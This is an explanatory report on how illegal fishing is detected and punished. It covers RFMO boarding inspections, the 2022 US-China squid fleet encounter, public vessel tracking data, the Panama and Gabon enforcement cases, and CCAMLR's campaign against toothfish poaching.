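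Many other findings have little to do with catch. Of the 134 potential violations that NPFC has recorded since 2018, 44 concerned vessel markings, such as letters of the wrong width. Three were significant breaches of a catch limit or quota, and 19 were failures to keep catch records.

The results also vary widely by inspecting country. In WCPFC's area, Canada and Australia noted possible infringements in 77% of their inspections, France in 43% and the United States in 31%. Korea noted none in its 14 inspections. Some patrols may pick out suspicious vessels, while others check a broader selection or look less closely. Inspectors also seem to disagree about what is serious. When they noted an infringement, US inspectors described it as serious in almost half of cases, compared with 4% for French inspectors.

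In the North Pacific, the share of inspections that found a possible violation fell from 50% in 2019 to 15% in 2025, but the countries doing the inspections also changed. The United States made 33 of the 36 inspections in 2019 and none in 2025. China, Korea and Russia made 28 of the 66 inspections in 2025 and found no possible violations. Six of China's ten inspections were of Chinese vessels. Canada and Japan, the only members that found possible violations that year, found them in 26% of their inspections. The change of inspectors therefore explains part of the fall, though probably not all of it.

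Infringement rates have also fallen in WCPFC's area, but its secretariat cannot tell whether this is because vessels are complying better or because inspectors are checking fewer things on each visit.

### The squid fleet encounter of 2022

In August 2022 the US Coast Guard cutter *James* approached a few hundred Chinese squid-fishing vessels near Ecuador's Galápagos Islands. It was the Coast Guard's first patrol against illegal fishing in the eastern Pacific. The crew boarded two vessels, but three others sped away. American officials said that one turned 90 degrees towards the cutter, which had to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. The Associated Press reconstructed the encounter from interviews with the Coast Guard and six unnamed US officials, in a report published by Fortune as *The real squid game* (2022).

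China sent a formal protest within days. Its foreign ministry said the inspections were unauthorised, ignored COVID protocols and put fishers' lives at risk. It called American behaviour "unsafe, opaque and unprofessional". The Coast Guard replied that its boarding team had been vaccinated and wore masks and gloves.

China's claim that the United States had no authority is hard to reconcile with SPRFMO's rules. China had not ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement, and Mercatus Center's *Advancing the International Law of the Sea* was still urging it to do so after the encounter. But China belonged to SPRFMO, whose convention applied the agreement's Articles 21 and 22 from 24 August 2015 unless members had agreed on other procedures. SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure Relating to Boarding and Inspection Procedures* (2015) records that they had not. The United States had also given notice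 of its plans, including pictures of the inspectors' badges, more than a year before the patrol.

The evidence about the ships' conduct is weaker, because China didn't give the Associated Press a detailed account. A later article, NDU Press' *Combating IUU Fishing in the South American Pacific* (2026), describes the turn as an attempt to ram the cutter. In 2022, the senior law enforcement officer aboard the *James* gave a milder account, saying the vessels mostly wanted to avoid the Americans.

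One of the three was the *Yong Hang 3*, a Panamanian-flagged refrigerated carrier. Panama's maritime authorities ordered it to cooperate, but it fled. Panama had therefore consented to the inspection but had no ship on the scene to enforce its order. Vessels have also refused boarding in the North Pacific, where NPFC has recorded 13 refusals since 2018.

### Objections to boarding

Some governments regard boarding by foreign officials as an intrusion on their sovereignty. When ICCAT discussed a boarding scheme for its whole area in 2016, one member insisted that it apply only to states that agreed to take part. Another doubted that the commission's convention allowed it. The United States replied that the convention specifically authorised such schemes and that ICCAT already had a joint one for eastern bluefin tuna. The members did not agree on a scheme.

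A 2024 paper to ICCAT argued that the law of the sea and the 1995 agreement already provide a basis for boarding. That answers the claim that boarding violates international law, but not the demand for consent, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. A better reply to that demand is that the flag state gives up very little. It can take back any case from the inspecting state, which is liable for damage if its inspectors act unlawfully or go further than the evidence justifies.

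China has also objected on safety grounds, opposing stronger procedures in SPRFMO in 2021 and arguing that armed patrols would endanger fishers. The 1995 agreement allows force only as far as necessary to protect inspectors or overcome obstruction. Unarmed inspectors would be less threatening to a crew but also less able to protect themselves aboard a hostile vessel. Patrols can sometimes avoid the risk by questioning a crew over the radio, although they cannot check the hold that way. Japan used radio questioning once in 2025, when the weather was too rough to board.

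Patrolling states also decide which vessels to stop, so they could use inspections to harass a rival's fleet. Chinese vessels received 53 of the 66 inspections in the North Pacific in 2025. Whether that share is disproportionate depends on what it is compared with.

| Flag | Active vessels | Fishing days | Inspections | Inspections per 1,000 fishing days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 179 | 32,359 | 53 | 1.6 |
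| Japan | 98 | 3,170 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Taiwan | 76 | 3,269 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Korea | 6 | 413 | 3 | 7.3 |
| Russia | 23 | 358 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Vanuatu | 4 | 203 | 3 | 14.8 |

Chinese vessels made up 46% of the active vessels but 81% of the fishing days, close to their 80% share of inspections. The rates for the smaller fleets are unreliable because one more boarding would change them a lot. Of the 23 vessels Canada inspected, 22 were Chinese, but that could reflect where Canada patrolled.

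The complaint has more support in WCPFC's area. In 2024, patrols inspected 9% of the Chinese vessels that had fished on the high seas and 7% of Taiwan's, but one of Japan's 381 and none of the United States' 159. American vessels have received three of the 1,510 inspections since 2008. They may fish where patrols seldom go, or other governments may consider them a low risk, but WCPFC's figures cannot rule out favouritism.

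Joint patrols can partly address a fleet's sense that it is being singled out. Canada and Japan exchanged inspectors during their 2026 patrols, according to National Fisherman. The fleet's own government can also take part in inspections. China registered to inspect vessels under WCPFC's scheme in 2024 and now has 26 patrol vessels on that register, though it had not reported an inspection under the scheme by early 2026.

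### From the inspection report to a penalty

In WCPFC's system, a boarding report that alleges a violation automatically opens a draft case file for each rule involved. The flag state investigates and reports one of four outcomes: no infraction, an infraction without a sanction, a warning, or a sanction. Only governments with an interest in the case can see the documents.

Many cases take a long time to resolve. In mid-2026, 98 alleged infringements from boardings in 2021–2025 were still open. The flag state was investigating 59 of them, and the other 39 were still listed as new cases.

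WCPFC's *Executive Director’s Annual Report on Technical and Compliance Matters* (2026) lists the accepted reasons for closing a case as "investigation not completed": the crew or master has changed, the owner no longer exists, the time limit for prosecution has passed, or the vessel has moved to a new flag whose government will not help. A slow flag state can therefore let a case lapse without deciding whether the vessel broke a rule.

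WCPFC charts the outcomes of boarding cases but does not publish overall totals. Flag states imposed sanctions for only 7% of the observers' complaints, described earlier, that they resolved. Boarding cases may end in sanctions more often, because inspectors can photograph evidence such as illegal gear.

Even a fairly strict flag state would need large penalties to deter violations. If a vessel has a 9% chance of inspection in a year, and the flag state punishes half of the offences that inspectors find, the penalty must exceed about 22 times the gain from cheating.

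Under NPFC's convention, once a serious violation is established, the flag state must order the vessel to stop fishing and, where appropriate, to leave the area until it has complied with all sanctions. A working group was asked to consider what else flag states should do, but no member agreed to lead the work and the group treated the task as finished, according to NPFC (2026). The secretariat may not learn what happened after a violation. In 2025, governments sent all their responses to inspection reports by email, and in at least one case left the secretariat out of the correspondence about a serious violation.

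### IUU vessel lists and the power to block them

If a flag state does not act, other RFMO members can try to put the vessel on a list of IUU vessels. Typically, a member nominates the vessel and submits evidence, a compliance committee reviews the case, and the full commission decides. The 1995 agreement lets members use the RFMO's procedures to deter an offending vessel from fishing on the high seas in the region until its flag state takes appropriate action.

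A listing can hurt an owner more than a fine would, because it is grounds for refusing the vessel entry to any port covered by the port agreement. But an RFMO can bind only its own members, as the Mercatus Center points out, so the owner may still find a port or buyer elsewhere.

The threat of listing is weakest against vessels whose flag states belong to the commission. Where the commission decides by consensus, any member can block a proposal, including the accused vessel's flag state. The flag state does not have to prove the vessel innocent. If 19 out of 20 governments accept the evidence and the flag state does not, the vessel stays off the list, as the *Palmer* did.

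A veto can also protect an innocent vessel, for example if a patrol has misidentified it or a group of governments wants to punish a rival. Excluding the flag state from decisions about its own vessels would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an ally could still object on its behalf. Consensus also favours vessels whose governments have a seat and are willing to defend them, so the list is a poor guide to which fleets break the rules.

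The United States faced this problem after the 2022 encounter. It reported to SPRFMO possible violations on the two vessels it had boarded, and considered asking the organization to blacklist vessels from the encounter and ban them from the South Pacific. China, which had protested against the inspections, would be represented at the organization's meeting.

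## Public vessel tracks and investigators outside government

A flag state can let a case against its own vessel lapse partly because few people outside its government can see the evidence. Most governments keep VMS records confidential, which keeps companies' fishing grounds secret but also lets a ministry decide who can question a track. When a government publishes its vessels' tracks, foreign officials, researchers, journalists and other fishers can check where they went.

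### What governments have released

In 2017, Indonesia became the first country to publish its VMS data. According to ECO Magazine's *Indonesia’s Fishing Vessel Tracking Data Made Available to Public*, it requires VMS on vessels above 30 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. Oceana estimates that the release added about 5,000 commercial vessels without AIS to Global Fishing Watch's public map. Global Fishing Watch offers to process VMS data free for any government that agrees to make them public. Its software labels each position as apparently fishing or not fishing.

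Peru followed in October 2018, publishing tracking data for at least 1,300 industrial vessels, ten times as many Peruvian vessels as the Global Fishing Watch map had shown from AIS, according to Oceana's *Peru’s Vessel Tracking Data Now Publicly Available Through Global Fishing Watch* (2018). Chile pledged in 2019 to release tracking data for more than 1,500 fishing and aquaculture vessels, according to Mongabay's *Chile pledges to make its fishing vessel tracking data public* (2019).

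| Country | First published | Vessels | Later evidence of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2017 | About 5,000 | Not named in a December 2021 update; listed as publishing in October 2026 |
| Peru | October 2018 | At least 1,300 | Updated in December 2021; listed in October 2026 |
| Panama | October 2019 | Foreign-owned vessels under its flag | Updated in December 2021; promised nearly 200 vessels of its national fleet in June 2026 |
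| Chile | After its 2019 pledge | More than 1,500 | Updated in December 2021; listed in October 2026 |

Indonesia's is the only feed whose status is in doubt. The December 2021 notice in Global Fishing Watch's *Data updates* names six Latin American countries, but the list follows the word "including", so Indonesia's absence does not show that its feed had stopped. allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026), an article by the aerospace researcher Wanjiku Chebet Kanjumba, lists Indonesia, Peru, Chile and Costa Rica as countries that publish vessel positions, but such a general statement is weak evidence of how recent Indonesia's public positions are.

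The delay before publication also varies. Peru's data appeared in near real time at the launch, while Belize's appear after three days, according to Global Fishing Watch. At 10 knots a vessel can travel 720 nautical miles in three days, so rivals cannot use the Belize data to follow it to a moving school of tuna. The delay gives much less protection to a skipper who has found a productive seamount, because rivals can still use the data to find the seamount three days later.

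There is little evidence that publishing vessel tracks by itself changes how crews fish. Publication also makes before-and-after comparisons misleading. When the number of visible Peruvian vessels rose tenfold, the map would have shown far more fishing even if no crew had changed its behavior. A fair test would need the government's confidential records from before the release and a similar fleet whose tracks stayed secret.

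### Indonesia's campaign against foreign vessels

Indonesia is the country most often held up as a success, and its fall in foreign fishing was real and large. But most of it came more than two years before the government published any tracks. Cabral, Mayorga and Clemence (2018), in *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing*, studied the policies behind it with a larger group of co-authors. The government adopted three:

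- It sank 318 boats that it said had fished illegally, most of them from Vietnam, the Philippines and Malaysia.
- From November 2014 it stopped renewing the permits of 1,132 foreign-owned or foreign-built vessels registered in Indonesia.
- It banned transfers of fish at sea in 2014. Local vessels could later resume them if they carried an observer, VMS and cameras.

The researchers compared fishing before and after these measures in several sets of data. In AIS records, foreign boats' fishing hours fell by more than 90%. Chinese vessels, which had fished 2,000–5,000 hours a month, accounted for much of the fall. Indonesia ranked thirteenth among countries for fishing by foreign fleets in 2014, and below eightieth in 2015 and 2016. Distant-water fishing was growing worldwide at the time, so a general retreat by these fleets cannot explain the change.

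AIS alone could exaggerate the fall, because a crew that has just lost its permit has a new reason to switch off the transmitter. Night-light images avoid that problem, and they showed 30% fewer boats immediately after the permits stopped. The images cannot show a boat's flag, but Indonesia's own register also showed a fall, of 27%, in the number of boats over 30 gross tonnes. The combined tonnage of those boats fell further, by 40%, because the largest were the most likely to go.

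Domestic fishing then began to replace foreign fishing. The night-light counts rose again in mid-2015 while foreign fishing stayed low, and VMS data showed Indonesian vessels spending more hours at sea, though part of that increase came from boats that had only just installed terminals. The government was also building 3,325 new boats, most of them small. Cabral and colleagues estimated that, even with these boats, total fishing pressure would be 25–35% lower than before.

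They then modelled what this could mean for skipjack tuna by 2035:

- With no action against IUU fishing and no control of the domestic fleet, the catch would fall by 59%.
- If Indonesia removed the foreign vessels but left its own fleet uncontrolled, the catch would still fall by 37%.
- If it also held its own fleet to the level that gives the largest sustainable catch, the catch would rise by 14%.

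These are projections, and nobody had yet measured a recovery of the stock. The fall in foreign fishing also does not show how much illegal fishing fell, since some of the expelled vessels had held permits. Because the government introduced all three policies at about the same time, researchers cannot use the data to separate the effect of sinking boats from that of cancelling permits. Satellites let outsiders confirm that the foreign fleet had gone, but removing it required government action.

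### How outside investigators build a case

Several organisations now do investigative work that only governments used to do. Oceana, a conservation group, created Global Fishing Watch with Google and SkyTruth, a non-profit that uses satellite images to study environmental damage. Trygg Mat Tracking (TMT), based in Norway, helps governments assess vessels' histories. In 2022 TMT and Global Fishing Watch set up the Joint Analytical Cell with a network of national enforcement officials to give governments intelligence on suspicious vessels, according to ADF Magazine's *Gabon, Global Fishing Watch Team Up to Fight IUU Fishing* (2025). TMT's former director, Duncan Copeland, argued that such work is most useful to ports, which must decide quickly whether to let a vessel in. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a London charity, interviews crew members about illegal fishing and abuse on board.

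No single record is enough, so investigators combine several.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AIS or VMS track | Where the vessel went and how fast | Whether the position is true, and whether the crew was fishing |
| Registries and licences | The vessel's flag and permissions | Whether another vessel is using its name |
| Satellite image | That a vessel was present, even without a signal | Usually the vessel's name |
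| Ownership records | Who controls the vessel, and which others they control | The real owner behind a shell company |
| Crew testimony | What the crew caught, hid or threw away | Whether the witness remembers correctly or has a grievance |

An investigation typically starts with a suspicious track, such as one showing a longliner moving slowly inside a closed area. The investigator looks up the vessel's licence and past names, then searches for an image or a witness that could confirm or contradict the suspicion.

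Sometimes the track alone gets a result. In an early case, officials showed the captain of the *Marshalls 203* a picture of his vessel's track inside a protected area of Kiribati, and he realised he had been caught, according to Business Insider's *Satellite watchers busted an illegal fishing vessel*. The shipping company paid Kiribati $2.6 million. A captain who gives in, unlike the fishers in Panama, spares the government from proving in court what the track means.

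### Fourteen longliners in the Cordillera de Coiba

Longlining is illegal throughout the Cordillera de Coiba, a marine protected area of about 67,900 square kilometres off Panama's Pacific coast. In January 2025, analysts at ARAP, Panama's fisheries authority, noticed 14 longliners apparently fishing there. ARAP alerted the navy and the environment ministry, then asked Global Fishing Watch to study the vessels' VMS tracks.

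According to Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence*, the analysts looked at each vessel's whole trip to learn how it normally travelled, because a longliner may move slowly without fishing. Officials checked the results against logbooks and landing declarations where they had them. In several cases, the analysts also found vessels moving at less than six knots on an irregular course inside the area, which Panamanian law prohibits whether or not the vessel is fishing. That rule helps prosecutors because slow movement is far easier to prove from a track than the presence of hooks in the water.

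On 20 January the authorities seized several longliners whose captains had ignored warnings to leave. Early reports, including Mongabay's *Panama conducts large illegal fishing bust in protected Pacific waters* (2025), put the number at six. The environment minister called the seizure the largest in Panama's history and said ARAP had detected ten more vessels, according to Panamá América's *Capturan varias embarcaciones involucradas en actividades de pesca ilegal*.

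Little more came out until CIAM, a Panamanian legal non-profit, obtained the government's files through freedom of information requests. Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025* (2026) used those files and answers from the two agencies to reconstruct the outcome. All 21 vessels were Panamanian-owned, and the authorities had seized seven of them.

| | Seven seized vessels | Fourteen other vessels |
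|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Found in the area, but with no gear in the water | VMS tracks |
| ARAP's first decision | Dismissed all seven cases | Fined all 14 owners |
| After appeal | – | 13 fines remained, the largest $12,000; eight were $10,000 |

ARAP therefore fined the vessels that the authorities had only tracked, but not those they had caught. ARAP said that several of the seized boats had no VMS, so it could not show that they had fished. CIAM's legal manager, Joana Abrego, replied that two of them had VMS and that the law required the others to carry it. ARAP answered that a different law took precedence.

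The owners of the 14 tracked vessels disputed ARAP's reading of the VMS records and said there was no direct evidence of fishing. Fishers told local reporters that the boats had only been passing through. That is hard to believe for at least six of the 21 boats, which stayed in the area for more than five days. But one vessel had 39 gaps in its VMS reports inside the area, and another had a gap of more than nine hours.

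ARAP upheld a fine in 13 of the 14 cases but reduced the amount in several. It had based the original fines on the value of the yellowfin tuna the vessels landed, then accepted on appeal that it could not attribute all of that catch to the protected area. The tracks were sufficient evidence to fine the vessels for being in the area, but not to base the fines on their catch.

A $10,000 fine is a lot of money for a small-boat owner in Panama, but it may not exceed the gain from fishing illegally. Some of the boats landed more than 6,800 kg of yellowfin on those trips. At a hypothetical price of $3 a kilogram, that catch would be worth over $20,000, although some of it may have come from legal waters. ARAP also temporarily suspended some licences, which adds to the cost.

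The environment ministry separately sanctioned 13 of the 21 vessels. The sanctions were still under appeal and unenforced in July 2026. Prosecutors opened criminal proceedings against everyone involved but have not disclosed the status of those cases.

Global Fishing Watch says that illegal activity in the area has since dropped, but its article gives no figures. In a sponsored Grist article, an environment ministry official also described a substantial decline. If the decline is real, the seizures and fines are at least as likely to have caused it as the tracking. VMS data also would not show boats without terminals, and several of the seized boats had none. Mongabay reports that ARAP is changing its vessel classes so that 119 more boats must carry VMS, which would extend the requirement to 61% of the longline fleet.

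### Three trawlers off Gabon

In Gabon, satellite data indicated where to look, and people on board collected the evidence. On 18 July 2026, fisheries inspectors, marines and a national parks officer were patrolling the Grand Sud reserve aboard the *Age of Union*, a ship owned by the conservation group Sea Shepherd, when they found five trawlers at work. According to the official communiqué quoted in Ivembi's *Pêche illégale au large de Mayumba* (2026), they stopped three, all flying the Congolese flag, and seized 20 t of catch. The other two refused to stop and escaped.

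Sea Shepherd's *Three Industrial Trawlers Arrested Fishing in Marine Protected Area in Gabon* (2026) adds that the trawlers were about 10 kilometres inside Gabonese waters. One cut its net loose and fled, but the patrol caught the vessel and recovered the net. None of the three had a valid licence or could produce its documents. Inspectors do not need software to tell whether an unlicensed trawler was fishing if they find fish on board.

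Accounts differ on how the patrol found the trawlers. According to Sea Shepherd, the *Age of Union*'s own radar identified them. Before the patrol, Global Fishing Watch had trained 25 Gabonese staff and written a report on high-risk areas and suspicious vessels. In its account, relayed by Quentin in *Satellite intelligence leads to illegal trawler arrests* (2026), the patrol used this analysis to concentrate on the five trawlers. Both accounts could be right, because the patrol could have used the report to decide where to search and then found the vessels by radar. But the arrests alone do not show how much the report helped. Operation Albacore, the partnership that ran the patrol, has arrested 16 vessels in ten years, most of them before this patrol. Comparing arrests per day at sea with and without such reports would be a better test.

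A third version appeared in the local newspaper L'Union, whose *Opération Albacor* says that navy patrol boats made the arrests on a Tuesday, without incident. The communiqué dates the arrests to Saturday 18 July and says the fisheries ministry took over the case on Tuesday 21 July, so the newspaper may have confused the two dates.

The owner of all three trawlers had reached a settlement with Gabon by 22 August. The case took about five weeks, while the one in Panama was still open after more than 18 months. Settling was quick, but no court tested the evidence. Quentin's report does not give the amount, so readers cannot judge whether the penalty would deter the owner.

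### From a suspicious track to proof

Evidence that is good enough to direct a patrol may be far too weak to justify a fine. Suppose 1,000 vessels cross a closed area in a year and 20 of them fish there. Software correctly flags 90% of those that fish and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 18 offenders and 49 innocent vessels, so

**chance that a flagged vessel fished = 18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%**

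If a patrol ship has no better lead, evidence with a one-in-four chance of being right is well worth following up, but fines based on it would punish the wrong owner almost three times out of four.

Investigators can also attach the right track to the wrong vessel. The names of the three trawlers off Gabon vary between accounts. One is *Ron Chang 19* in the communiqué and *Rong Chang 19* elsewhere, and another is *Chang Hui 1*, *Chang Hui 01* or *Chang Hiu 01*. This does not matter with the crew in custody, but an analyst who searched a registry for the wrong spelling could miss the vessel's history or find another ship's. If the vessel has a registration number that stays with the hull for life, that number is safer to use than a name.

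Rules on admissibility differ between countries, but a screenshot of a public map is weak evidence anywhere, because it shows positions that somebody else collected and labels that an algorithm assigned. A stronger case would include the original messages from the satellite provider or monitoring centre, a record of who has handled them since, proof that the terminal was on that vessel, and an expert who can explain the labels and how often they are wrong. Panama's authorities had an advantage because they used their own VMS records. ARAP also set the reduced fines itself, so the result does not show how an independent court would treat the same tracks.

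### More leads than officials can check

On 23 September 2026, Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership with Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute in Seattle, to build AI agents for ocean monitoring. Ai2 already runs Skylight, a platform that more than 300 organisations in about 70 countries use to watch for suspicious vessels. An agent called Shippy picks out events such as a vessel disappearing from tracking or two ships meeting at sea, and passes them to a person for review. The partners want to build more agents that search other datasets and gather information about suspicious vessels, according to the Grist article.

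This could help a government with few analysts, but even a low error rate could produce many false alarms. Skylight makes about 290,000 vessel detections a week, presumably including many repeat sightings of the same ships. If an agent wrongly flagged one detection in a thousand, it would produce 290 false alarms a week. Both organisations say people will remain responsible for judging the evidence. That protects an innocent skipper only if the reviewer has time to check the underlying track and does not simply approve the agent's summary.

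The Grist article credits data from Global Fishing Watch and Ai2 with detecting the 14 longliners in Panama and leading to the record seizure. But Global Fishing Watch itself says that ARAP noticed them first, and according to the government's files, the vessels that the authorities seized were not these 14.

### Donors and willing governments

Outside investigators depend on donors, who like to see results. The conservation group WildAid says the Bezos Earth Fund, the Canadian government and others fund its work to protect the Cordillera de Coiba. Such groups have a reason to publicise arrests and less reason to follow up on fines that are later reduced. In Panama, a legal non-profit and a news outlet did the follow-up. Donors can also leave, and a grant-funded monitoring programme may end with its grant.

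Investigators outside government cannot board a vessel or punish its owner, even with secure funding. The *Red Rooster III* had visited the waters around Mexico's Revillagigedo reserve for years, and on one approach it apparently switched off its AIS. At the reserve managers' request, Global Fishing Watch supplied a detailed history of its movements. When the case was reported, Mexico had never sanctioned the vessel, and its only known penalty was a $40,000 fine in California in 2018.

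Kanjumba reached a similar conclusion about the Somali Basin after she and her supervisor designed a satellite system to monitor it almost constantly. They estimated it would cost about $347 million over five years, or $25 per confirmed detection. She considers that affordable compared with the estimated $11 billion or more that illegal fishing costs African economies each year, and says the real limit is enforcement.

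More governments are promising to share information. In June 2026, 15 governments, including seven in Africa, signed a declaration in Mombasa to open up data on who owns fishing vessels and where they operate.

### What fishers lose when tracks are public

Fishers who object to publication have a reasonable case. A public track can reveal fishing grounds that a skipper spent years finding. It can also make an honest crew look guilty, because anyone can see the label "apparently fishing" without knowing what the licence allows. Supporters answer that the fish belong to the public and that large vessels already broadcast their positions by AIS. That answer is weaker for a 12-metre boat with no AIS, whose owner has fewer fishing grounds to choose from and less money to contest an accusation.

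Governments can avoid some of the harm by delaying publication, and investigators can avoid some by asking owners for their side before naming them. Mongabay contacted four of the fishers that Panama had sanctioned. Three did not reply, and the fourth did not agree to speak on the record.

Secrecy can also leave fishers with no way to show that the rules apply equally. One of the Panamanian protesters suggested that the government was protecting large foreign vessels at local people's expense. Until 2026 Panama published tracks only for foreign-owned vessels under its flag, so the public could not compare them with the local longliners. In June Panama promised to add nearly 200 vessels, including longliners and shrimp trawlers, according to Global Fishing Watch's *At Our Ocean Conference, Panama charts a new course in fisheries transparency*.

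## Toothfish poaching in the Southern Ocean

Patagonian toothfish, which restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, is a large deep-water fish that lives around southern South America and the islands of the Southern Ocean. In the late 1990s, poachers in Antarctic waters probably took more of it than licensed vessels did. Governments responded with almost every check described so far. An industry representative estimated in World Fishing that the illegal catch has since fallen by more than 95%.

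### The fishery and its commission

CCAMLR, the commission that manages Antarctic marine life, works under a convention that took effect in 1982 and covers about 35 million square kilometres. Members must consider the animals that depend on a fish stock as well as the stock itself. The area includes high seas and the zones around French, Australian and South African islands, where those governments can arrest foreign vessels.

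Soviet vessels began longlining for toothfish around South Georgia, in the South Atlantic, in 1988–89. CCAMLR members reported the first violations in 1993, and by 1996 poaching had spread to the Indian Ocean, according to the commission's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world’s first catch document scheme*. In the 1997–98 season, observers sighted more than 40 unlicensed vessels in South Africa's zone around the Prince Edward Islands alone.

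Toothfish sold for about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s and sells for about $30 today. Early poachers had lightly fished stocks and little chance of meeting a patrol. Australia's Heard Island is 4,100 kilometres from the nearest Australian port, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean*. At 10 knots, a patrol ship needs more than nine days to get there.

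### How scientists estimated the illegal catch

CCAMLR's scientists needed to know how much the poachers took, because a stock assessment has to include every fish removed. Miller (2004), in *Patagonian Toothfish*, explains the usual method. For each unlicensed vessel that somebody had sighted, the scientists calculated

**illegal catch = catch per day × days fished per trip × trips per year**

Estimates of the illegal catch included only vessels that someone had seen, and used the daily catch from the nearest legal fishery. A vessel that caught 5 t a day for 40 days on each of three trips would add 600 t to the total.

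The scientists could also estimate catches from the toothfish that vessels unloaded in southern Africa and Mauritius. In October 1997, CCAMLR's working group on fish stocks tried both methods for the 1996–97 season.

| Toothfish catch, 1996–97 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Reported, inside and outside CCAMLR's area | 32,991 |
| Unreported, estimated from landings | 74,000–82,200 |
| Unreported, estimated from sightings | 38,000–42,800 |

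Adding the landings estimate to the reported catch gives 107,000–115,000 t. The working group heard that about 130,000 t had reached the world market in the past year, which supports the higher estimate. But Miller warns that trade figures can count the same fish twice, for example when a country imports toothfish for processing and then exports it. Some of the fish might also have come from seamounts north of CCAMLR's area, although these are small and lie at the edge of the species' range. The scientists could not reconcile the two estimates.

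CCAMLR later revised its figures several times. By 2010 its estimate for Patagonian toothfish in that peak season was 32,673 t, according to the Coalition of Legal Toothfish Operators (COLTO), an industry body. That is less than half the estimate based on landings.

Sources also describe the peak differently because they compare the illegal catch with different totals. Agnew (2000), in *The illegal and unregulated fishery for toothfish in the Southern Ocean*, put the illegal catch at four times the regulated catch in 1997. The Australian Antarctic Division's *A history of the Patagonian toothfish fishery* gives two to three times the legal catch "from all sources", which would include legal fishing outside CCAMLR's area.

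The poachers' longlines also killed seabirds that dived for the bait. According to Scoop, New Zealand minister Simon Upton estimated the toll in 1999 at 175,000–250,000 birds.

### Checks on vessels that had asked permission

CCAMLR added its checks one at a time, and many of the early ones applied only to vessels that already had a licence.

| Introduced | Check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Scheme for observers on licensed vessels | No observers on unlicensed vessels |
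| 1997 | Licences for members' vessels; procedure for listing IUU vessels | Owners could change a ship's name and flag |
| 1998 | VMS on licensed toothfish vessels | Flag states held the position data |
| 2000 | Catch documents | False statements about where fish came from |
| 2004 | Centralized VMS, with flag states forwarding positions to the secretariat | False positions, and vessels without VMS |

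France and Australia were meanwhile patrolling around their islands, and arrested 18 vessels between 1997 and 1999.

CCAMLR's observers are more independent than many tuna observers because they must come from a country other than the vessel's flag state. In the 1996–97 season, they sailed on all 16 licensed trips around South Georgia and in the Ross Sea region. They could not record poachers' catches, but CCAMLR later asked them to report other vessels they saw.

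Of the 90 vessels that the working group linked to unregulated fishing in 1996–97, 46 flew the flag of a CCAMLR member and so were that member's responsibility. Most of those known to come from non-member countries were registered in Panama or Belize. In 1997 members adopted a scheme against non-members' vessels, based on one in the north-west Atlantic that restricted landings and transfers (Federal Register, 1998). Vessels could still unload in countries that ignored the scheme.

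### How catch documents follow the fish

A poacher can avoid observers and VMS, but still has to sell the fish. CCAMLR began designing trade controls in 1998, and its catch documentation scheme took effect on 7 May 2000. ICCAT had used documents to monitor trade in bluefin tuna since 1992, but CCAMLR's scheme also covers landings and requires governments to verify where the fish came from. It works roughly as follows:

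1. The flag state authorises the vessel to fish and gives it a numbered catch document. The skipper records the weight of toothfish and where and when the vessel caught it.
2. When the vessel reaches port, inspectors check that the catch agrees with the document, under rules set out in the Office of Oceans Affairs' *New Conservation Measures for Antarctic Fishing Under the Auspices of CCAMLR*.
3. Before anyone exports the fish, a government official validates an export document that links the shipment to the original catch. A country that sells the fish on must issue a re-export document.
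4. Importing countries in the scheme refuse toothfish that arrives without the right documents.
5. CCAMLR's secretariat uses the records to trace the trade, including sales to countries outside the commission.

Under the scheme, officials can presume that undocumented fish are illegal until the trader shows otherwise. The scheme applies to toothfish caught anywhere in the world, so a trader cannot avoid it by claiming that a shipment came from north of Antarctic waters.

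By 2004 the scheme covered more than 90% of the world trade, and toothfish without documents sold for at least 20% less, according to Miller. That discount alone would not ruin a poacher. At the $5,000 a tonne that Miller used to value landed fish, a 200 t cargo would sell for $1 million with documents and $800,000 at a 20% discount.

A trader who wanted the full price for poached toothfish could forge a catch document or use a genuine one twice. With paper documents, a buyer might not know that someone had already used the same one for another shipment. CCAMLR later moved to an electronic system that lets officials check a document against a central record. This makes forgery and reuse harder, but a corrupt official can still validate a false entry.

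False statements about where fish were caught are harder to stop. A skipper could fish illegally inside CCAMLR's area, then write on a genuine document that the catch came from the high seas outside it. CCAMLR's members passed a resolution on using VMS to check such claims, especially for the western Indian Ocean.

The records also contain many ordinary mistakes. CCAMLR's October 2021 *Report of the Standing Committee on Implementation and Compliance (SCIC)* counted 871 cases in which exports had apparently broken the document rules. Chile had validated 377 export documents, covering 23% of its exports, after the declared export date. Chile blamed administrative errors, and several members thought the rules and the electronic form used confusing terms for the dates. The explanation is plausible, but so many innocent errors make deliberate violations harder to spot.

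### The pursuits

Coastal states cannot patrol the whole Southern Ocean, but the law of the sea lets them chase a suspect from their waters onto the high seas if the pursuit is uninterrupted. In March 2001, Australia suspected the *South Tomi*, registered in Togo, of fishing illegally around Heard Island. It arrested the ship off South Africa, with South African help. The *South Tomi* had more than 100 t of toothfish on board, worth at least $500,000 at Miller's price, far more than the A$136,000 fine. Australia also confiscated the ship, which was a larger loss to the owner than the fine.

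Australia arrested the Russian-flagged *Volga* in 2002, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered Australia to release it if the owner posted a bond of A$1.92 million. Nobody paid the bond, which was close to the ship's commercial value, and Australia sent the ship to be scuttled.

In August 2003, Australian officials chased the Uruguayan-registered *Viarsa 1* for 21 days and 3,900 nautical miles, until South African and British help allowed them to arrest it in the Atlantic. It had 85 t of toothfish on board. In 2005, an Australian jury acquitted the captain and crew members on trial.

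The pursuers had kept the ship in sight, but the authorities also had to prove that it had fished inside Australia's zone, and the toothfish on board were not proof of that. A crew arrested with a full hold could therefore still be acquitted.

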